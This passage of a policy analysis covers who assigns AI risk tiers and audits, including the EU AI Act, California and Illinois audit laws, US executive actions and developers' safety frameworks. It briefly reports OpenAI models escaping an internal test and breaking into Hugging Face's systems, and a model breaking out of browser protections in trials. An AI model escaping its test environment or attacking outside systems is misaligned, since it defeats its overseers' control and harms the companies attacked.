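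Congress kept delegation but limited it. A law of December 2020 gave the FAA a role in approving the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and restricted delegation for critical design features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The last provision is the most relevant to risk tiers because the hazard category depends on those assumptions. Once the FAA has checked them, it may still leave much of the testing to the company.

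### Private regulators for AI

Several proposals would create a market of private overseers for AI. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy oversight from one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Because each company would choose its own regulator, the government would have to stop regulators from competing by being lenient.

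*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary arrangement. Developers that joined would have to meet the standards of a government-authorised private body. In return, they would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball argues that government agencies adapt too slowly for frontier AI, and wants several private bodies to try different methods. He also proposes overseeing companies instead of individual models, because developers update models almost weekly and any threshold soon goes out of date. This would shift the emphasis from a model's tier to the private body's judgement of the whole company.

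The legal protection gives developers a reason to join, but it also makes a lenient certificate more valuable. Under Gujarat's old rules, a false report helped a plant avoid penalties from the regulator. Under Ball's proposal, a false certificate could also weaken the claims of people the model had harmed. He includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but their success would depend largely on how closely the government watched the private bodies.

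### California's verification organisations

California's SB 813 began as a bill of this kind. The 2025 version would have protected developers from injury and property claims if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified their AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies. Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which are often on opposite sides, both opposed the bill.

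By July 2026 the bill had changed a great deal, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version with a seven-member state commission and two sets of standards. Ordinary auditors could have checked a system against the minimum that state law requires, while "independent verification organisations" would have decided whether it deserved a higher safety rating. This would have made accredited third parties classifiers in the full sense, although the higher rating would have signalled quality without adding duties.

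Fathom still sponsored the bill, and supporters included the Omidyar Network, Oakland Privacy and the Alliance for Secure AI. The trade group TechNet opposed it, warning of conflicting state schemes. At the time, Ohio was considering a similar bill and Connecticut was considering a pilot. The Chamber of Commerce said it would remain opposed unless legislators amended the bill. It argued that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI.

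California's governor signed a weaker version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has no commission, no two-level standard and no immunity. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating verification organisations and procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to hire a verification organisation. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive. The law therefore accredits reviewers but doesn't give them power to assign a risk tier.

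The developer may pay the reviewer at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. That rule prevents an explicit bonus for a favourable finding, but it would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where the fee for one report mattered less to an auditor than the prospect of being hired again.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). After that date, auditors must be registered to audit the controls that state AI laws require. People will be able to report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators relaxed this safeguard, and the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

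### Compulsory audits in Illinois and Congress

Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year and caps the penalty at $1 million the first time a developer breaks it and at $3 million for each violation after that. The first penalty is therefore at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

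From 1 January 2028, the developer must hire the auditor itself (DLA Piper, 2026). Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can see the full report. The report must describe any material departures from the law, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and the auditor's conflicts of interest.

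The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. An auditor might report that a company ignored one of its own danger thresholds, but the law does not let the auditor change the model's tier. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while much of the technology industry lobbied against it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York had passed a similar audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiations strongly influenced by industry.

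The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, drafted in Congress by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would create a national scheme with audits twice a year. A federal centre would license the verification organisations and could suspend their licences. It would also review their findings and refer possible violations to the attorney general. Developers would have to give auditors unredacted documents and access to staff. Auditors would be protected from lawsuits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. This protection may persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it would also remove one reason to audit carefully.

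Groups from industry, civil society and labour opposed the June draft (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). In July its sponsors introduced a narrower bill on audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Fathom defended the approach, arguing that the public depends almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose (Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*). That is a good argument for outside review, though Fathom has promoted verification organisations for years and once hoped to become a certifier.

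Anthropic has also proposed a compulsory system. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules modelled on agencies such as the FAA, under which a qualified third party would test the largest models for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company's accompanying framework would let the evaluator publish its disagreements with the developer's own risk estimate. It also suggests government funding or a pooled fund, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. The 737 MAX is a reason for caution about the aviation comparison, because the FAA relied on Boeing's own hazard rating when it decided what to examine.

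### How the AI proposals compare with Gujarat

None of these schemes would assign auditors at random, and only Anthropic's clearly addresses central payment.

| Proposal | Status in late 2026 | Random assignment | Central payment | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, voluntary, criteria due by 2028 | No | No, but fees can't depend on results | No, but the state can investigate misconduct |
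| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits start in 2028 | No | No | No, but officials can read the full report |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, with a narrower House bill introduced in July | No | No | Partial: a federal centre reviews findings |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | No | Suggested | No, but evaluators can publish criticism |
| Ball's private governance | Academic proposal | No | No | Partial: the government oversees private bodies |
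| Regulatory markets | Academic proposal | No | No | Partial: the government checks outcomes |

Repeating part of an audit is a stronger safeguard than reading the audit report. In Gujarat, a regulator who only read the reports would have concluded that plants across the state were just below the legal limit.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop standards for frontier AI audits. AVERI does not plan to audit companies itself. It has proposed four "AI assurance levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. A week of testing a public model would support a low level, while deep and continuing access to the company could support a higher one. The levels grade the audit, not the model, so a dangerous model could have a high assurance level. They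 would help readers spot a shallow audit, but they don't change who hires the auditor.

An evaluator who needs a developer's models or computing depends on that developer, unlike a plant inspector who carries a portable instrument. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated an attack involving OpenAI models, known as the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of computing credits free for the work, and METR used a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. This doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong, but a central fund that paid only auditors' salaries would still leave them dependent on the developer for the most expensive part of the job.

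The small number of frontier developers also makes Gujarat's design harder to copy. When California was considering AB 1405, business groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". Some of the few qualified evaluators will also have worked for a developer or received its support. Suppose six developers need an audit each year and three firms are qualified. If one firm has a conflict of interest with a developer, that developer knows it will get one of the other two. Repeating one audit a year as a back-check would add about a sixth to the total cost, and a firm that did two audits would have a one-in-three chance of being checked. That is a strong deterrent, but six audits a year are too few to show which firm is consistently lenient. A regulator would learn more by giving two firms the same model and tier criteria, without telling either what the other had concluded.

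## Who declares a general-purpose or frontier model to be in the top tier

Laws such as the Illinois audit requirement apply only to developers of very large models, so someone first has to decide which models qualify. In the EU, California and New York, the developer decides first, by counting the computing operations it used for training. A provider in the EU must report a high count to the European Commission, which can also put a model in the top tier on its own initiative. A developer in California does not have to report its count to anyone. In the summer of 2026, US federal officials picked individual models themselves, without using a count.

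### Counting, notifying and objecting in the EU

The top tier in the EU AI Act is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their providers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 51, a model belongs in the tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers and officials could argue about that at length, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

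The provider does the counting. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 allow two methods. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the training time. The other starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. The provider must add the computing used for later training and for generating synthetic training data. The guidelines accept an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, so an honest provider could report 0.9 × 10²⁵ after using almost 1.2 × 10²⁵.

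Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission can learn about a model before it is trained.

The provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the computing used to train it. Suppose a company uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a badly designed model that performs no better than those its competitors released two years earlier. The company has a reasonable case because the Act compares capabilities with the current frontier, and the case gets easier to make as the frontier advances. But the provider has to prove it, and if the Commission rejects the argument as too weak, the model stays in the tier. Nothing in Article 52 suspends the provider's duties while the Commission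 decides.

The Commission can also itself designate a model, including one that a provider failed to notify or one trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission says a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This power matters more as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

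Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the top tier or poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate, once it has informed the board of member state representatives, but it does not have to designate the model.

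Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a designated provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. It can also challenge the decision in the EU courts.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Negligence is enough for a fine, so a developer that carelessly miscounts the operations used to train its model and fails to notify the Commission can be fined without proof of intent, unlike the vendor of a misclassified hiring tool.

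### The first months of enforcement

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties, which implies that the Office already had some idea of which models were in the tier. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could alert it to unreported models.

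The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests about their security practices but would not name them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not send the security questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients.

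These reports mention no designation, no rejected argument and no published list of models in the tier. Some designations or rejections may have taken place in private, because the Act does not require anyone to announce a notification. But Article 52 requires the Commission to publish the list and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

A public, official list of top-tier models would make errors much easier to spot. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025. Anyone could compare that count with the official list and ask about missing models. Without a list, an outsider can't tell whether a provider failed to notify the regulator, notified it but successfully argued against the classification, or never crossed the threshold.

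Unreleased models are a further problem. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 虎嗅网 points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could therefore argue that it owes no notification for a model it never meant to sell. The two-week rule suggests otherwise, because requiring notice of a model that *will* cross the threshold would make little sense if the duty began only at release. That argument works well for a model on its way to market, but is much weaker for one that a company intends to keep for its own researchers.

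### How the EU counts the users of large platforms

The EU has more experience with a similar arrangement under its Digital Services Act. That law's top tier covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies publish their own user numbers every six months, and the Commission designates those that qualify.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms and ChatGPT as a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). All three must comply by the end of November, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

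Designation can be slow even when a company reports a number far above the threshold. OpenAI's published figure for ChatGPT's search feature rose from about 41 million monthly users in the six months to March 2025 to about 120 million in the six months to September. The Commission designated ChatGPT eleven months after that second period ended, probably in part because it had to decide what kind of service a chatbot is. Top-tier duties under the Digital Services Act begin only after designation, so OpenAI went nearly a year without them. Under the AI Act, a model enters the top tier when it crosses the threshold, so a slow Commission does not postpone the duties.

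Companies have also disputed how to count users. The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only its service for other sellers counts as a platform. It had about 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 31 million should count, based on the other sellers' share of sales. In September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld Zalando's designation. Zalando couldn't show which users had seen other sellers' offers, so the Commission was entitled to count all 83 million.

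Pornhub's owner reported 33 million users, well under the threshold of 45 million. The Commission investigated, concluded that the site was above the threshold and designated it in December 2023, and the owner sued. Amazon accepted its user count but argued that putting marketplaces in the top tier violated its fundamental rights, and it lost in November 2025. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the supervision fees the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the fee decisions instead of in a delegated act.

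The Zalando judgment could matter for AI because a developer's computing records have a similar gap. The same chips run failed experiments, tests and several models at once, so someone has to decide which operations belong to which model. If a court treated compute as the Zalando judgment treated users, a developer that could not separate the operations would have to count them all, which would give it a good reason to keep better records.

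The Pornhub case will be harder to repeat with AI developers. The Commission could compare the figure from Pornhub's owner with outside firms' measurements of web traffic, but no outside firm measures how many operations a developer runs in its data centres.

### Coverage in California and New York

California's SB 53 has no notification requirement. A developer determines for itself whether it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it has trained a "frontier model" (one above the 10²⁶ threshold) and that it and its affiliates passed the $500 million revenue test in the previous year. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks it sees in its internal use of its models. It doesn't have to disclose in any of these documents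 how many operations it used to train a model.

Under SB 53, a developer that concludes it isn't covered files nothing, like a New York employer that decides the city's hiring law doesn't apply to its software. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine under the EU AI Act would be about 300 times as large. Smaller frontier developers have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about new models, but the SB 53 fines apply only to large developers.

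The revenue test is easy to check, at least for companies that publish accounts. To check compute, the attorney general would have to demand records in an investigation, and would first need a reason to suspect the company. An employee could provide that reason, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks while government bodies verify their claims. It says California still has to decide which companies the law should cover. The state can currently verify the claims of companies that come forward, but it has no routine way to find companies that should have come forward but didn't.

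The operations that a developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model also count towards California's threshold. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model, 1 × 10²⁵ more to produce its first release, and another 4 × 10²⁵ to produce an improved second release. No single stage reaches the threshold, but the second release has taken 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in total, so it is a frontier model.

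SB 53 seems to have a gap when two companies share the work of training a model. It defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. If one company trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another uses 4 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the resulting model is over the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer. The same wording exempts a start-up that makes small changes to someone else's very large model, which is presumably why legislators chose it.

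New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's definitions closely, so developers will also decide for themselves whether they are covered. The main difference is that large developers must file a disclosure statement, listing their owners and contacts, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will therefore know which companies consider themselves covered and can ask why a well-known developer is missing. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

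### What Anthropic's compute figure means for outside checks

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high.

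Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If he meant typical Claude models, his figure was at least ten times too high. He may still be right about the largest ones. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread about Anthropic's statement, noted that Anthropic said "most", so its biggest models could have used more than 10²⁶.

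Outsiders can misjudge whether a model crosses a compute threshold because they have to guess how long training took and how fast the chips ran, both of which the company knows. Suppose an analyst believes that a company trained a model on 50,000 chips for 60 days, that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the chips ran at 40% of that speed. The total is about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, just over California's threshold. If the chips ran at 30% instead, or the training took 45 days, the total is about 7.8 × 10²⁵ and the model is under the threshold.

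Analysts also estimate a model's training compute from its performance, but better algorithms make these estimates unreliable, because a developer with more efficient methods will appear to have used more compute than it did. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026).

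An outside estimate is therefore a poor basis for accusing a developer of putting a model in too low a tier. If estimates tend to be too high, an attorney general who relied on them would waste time on models that were correctly left out, and a developer that had broken the law could defend itself by citing past overestimates. Estimates are still useful for deciding whose records to ask for, especially when they are at least ten times the threshold. Invoices from cloud companies could then help, although they show how much computing a developer bought, not which model it was used for.

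Anthropic's figure is no easier to verify. Developers usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a downside. A low figure makes a company look efficient to investors. However, Anthropic doesn't seem to have published its figure to escape regulation. Since June it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most companies.

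Anthropic could still be a frontier developer under SB 53 despite this figure, because training even one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is enough. It published a framework under the law in December 2025. The figure may affect the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model, which would not apply to a Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but the law would not require a less forthcoming company with similar models to do so.

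Even for a particular model, "under 10²⁶" does not quite mean "under the statutory threshold". According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run, which brings it close to California's rule. For a model built on an earlier release, California's total would also have to include the computing used for that release. The EU also counts the generation of synthetic data, so its total is larger still. Whether the EU's rules cover a model is less likely to be in doubt, though, since a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations is below California's threshold but seven times the EU's.

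### Models that US officials chose themselves

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not offer again until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026) concludes in *The Many Open Questions* that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

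The White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August but has not published it. According to Conner, outsiders don't know which models it covers or who has been allowed to read it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes it as applying to certain models whose code the developer keeps private. If so, the framework would leave out open models, which is surprising on safety grounds because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could switch off its models within days.

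In June, Commerce Department officials chose the two Anthropic models for a restricted tier, and the administration chose GPT-5.6 by making a request that OpenAI would have found awkward to refuse. The government published no criteria for either decision.

| Scheme | Who puts the model or company in the top tier | Published criteria | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider by notifying, or the Commission by designating | 10²⁵ operations, or the factors in Annex XIII | Argue in the notification, ask for reassessment after six months, or sue |
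| Digital Services Act | The Commission, usually from the company's own count | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Sue |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Nothing to object to unless the attorney general sues |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | Much the same as California's | Much the same as in California |
| US federal actions in 2026 | Federal officials | None | No published procedure under the framework |

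There is a reasonable case for letting officials choose. A model's danger depends on what it can do, and Anthropic's figures show that a threshold based on a count of operations can miss very capable models. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and broken into outside databases. An official who has seen a model do this in testing can act in days, while legislators need months to change a threshold. Some secrecy may also be justified. If officials published a detailed list of the hacking tasks that trigger a restriction, foreign governments would learn what American models can do, and developers could train their models to score just below the trigger.

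The order also has defenders outside the government. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers it useful scaffolding for a workable system and mainly regrets that it isn't mandatory. Because the framework is voluntary, the least cautious company can stay out. After 12 June, however, any company considering this had to take into account that the Commerce Department might force it to withdraw a model.

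Heath (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, arguing that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency has to publish a proposal, hear objections and defend the result in court. Allen, writing for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, finds no legal authority for the framework. He warns that the executive branch can now decide which companies may release their products and which customers get them, and he accuses the administration of past retaliation against AI companies. That accusation is hard to settle when officials have so much discretion. Published criteria would let a competitor or a judge check whether officials had treated Anthropic as they would have treated any other company.

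A statute that makes review compulsory and publishes its criteria would remedy both complaints. Many companies might even prefer one, because a strict rule is easier to plan for than a letter that may arrive on launch day. The technology industry had backed Trump expecting light regulation, but by late June some in it wanted a return to the Biden administration's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

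The lack of criteria also makes it impossible to say whether the government put any of these models in the wrong tier. Anthropic's models came back after 19 days, which could mean that the company had fixed a real danger, that officials had overestimated the danger, or that the two sides had struck a deal.

The secrecy may also affect other governments. Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, the EU's AI Office might have to classify an unreleased American model from the provider's documents alone.

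Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on 1 September 2026 to obtain the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. If a court orders the government to release the text, developers outside the arrangement could check their own models against it for the first time.

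## Capability levels that developers assign to their own models

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework but lets them define the tiers in it. Developers call these tiers capability levels because they depend on what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer also runs the tests, decides which level the results support and chooses the safeguards.

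### Three company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. The policy has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, help with novel ones, AI systems trusted enough that they could commit serious sabotage, and automated research. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a weapon capable of causing a catastrophe, Anthropic applies its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model.

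Anthropic's policy does not specify which test results put a model over a threshold. The company dropped predefined tests in October 2024, partly because its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Its experts now weigh all the evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic created, are told afterwards. Their approval is needed only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

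At least 200 Anthropic employees can read the full Risk Report, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the redactions keep readers from judging the conclusions and it has concluded that a model crosses the automated-research threshold. Anthropic's classification of a model can therefore determine whether an outside review is required. The Trust can also request a review, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

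Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) replaced that promise with plans for the company and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says this candour is better than promises the company wouldn't keep, but notes that the policy's new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

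OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, in each area of risk. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could create new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Outsiders see the system card, a safety report that OpenAI publishes with a new model.

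OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It is unclear how the company now organises its assessment staff. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

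Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. Google runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching these levels. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, an internal body must approve a written safety case before broad release. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas and a section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section thin, because Google still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

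### The EU code of practice

All three companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. For each systemic risk, a signatory defines its own tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It explains which level of risk it considers acceptable and why. It gives the Commission's AI Office its framework and a report on each new model, and normally has to bring in independent evaluators.

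The AI Office can question a signatory's tiers and fine a provider that breaches the AI Act, but it does not approve the tiers beforehand. Because the code sets no common thresholds, two signatories could put equally capable models in different tiers. Companies have begun to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU code and California's law. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of those practices.

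### Upgrades without proof

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. In one trial, people using the model scored about two and a half times as high on a bioweapons planning task as people with only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out the capability threshold for ASL-3 in earlier models, but concluded that it could no longer do so. In July 2025, OpenAI used similar reasoning to treat ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology.

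| Model | Date | Level the developer chose | What the developer said about the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 protections | Could not rule out the need for them |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | High in biology | Not definitive |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | High in biology, below High in cybersecurity | Expected models to reach High in cybersecurity soon |
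| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High in cybersecurity | Not definitive |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Below the automated-research threshold | Increasingly hard to be confident |
| Astra | September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Meets the definition |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Below the automated-research threshold | Uncertain |

In the precautionary cases, the developer assigned the model a higher level because it couldn't show that the model belonged at a lower one. The FDA's Class III default works the same way, except that an AI developer can choose when to apply the principle. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.6 below the automated-research threshold, though it acknowledged that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than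 Claude Opus 4.5.

These upgrades are evidence against the suspicion that developers always choose the lowest level they can defend. They don't show how often developers get the level right, because a company that wrongly leaves a model at a lower level doesn't announce it. Upgrading is also easier once the safeguards exist. Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 seven months before it used them, and OpenAI could reuse its biology safeguards on successive models.

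### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of leaving out safeguards that this level required. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. If the group was right, OpenAI may have broken California's law, which also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

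OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Its safety report for the model said the extra safeguards were needed only if the model had High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had also found the passage hard to interpret, and concluded that High cybersecurity capability "probably" called for misalignment safeguards when OpenAI used a model internally on a large scale.

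That "probably" supports OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear, but it also shows that the Midas Project's reading was natural. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule and then settled its meaning in a document accompanying the product, when the stricter reading could have delayed the release. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes this as evading the rules. No enforcement action over the release is publicly known.

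Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had failed to apply a safeguard everywhere, though nobody had assigned a model the wrong capability level.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

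OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

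OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Because OpenAI accepted these delays and the extra computing, its decision on Astra is better evidence of restraint than an upgrade that only reuses existing filters.

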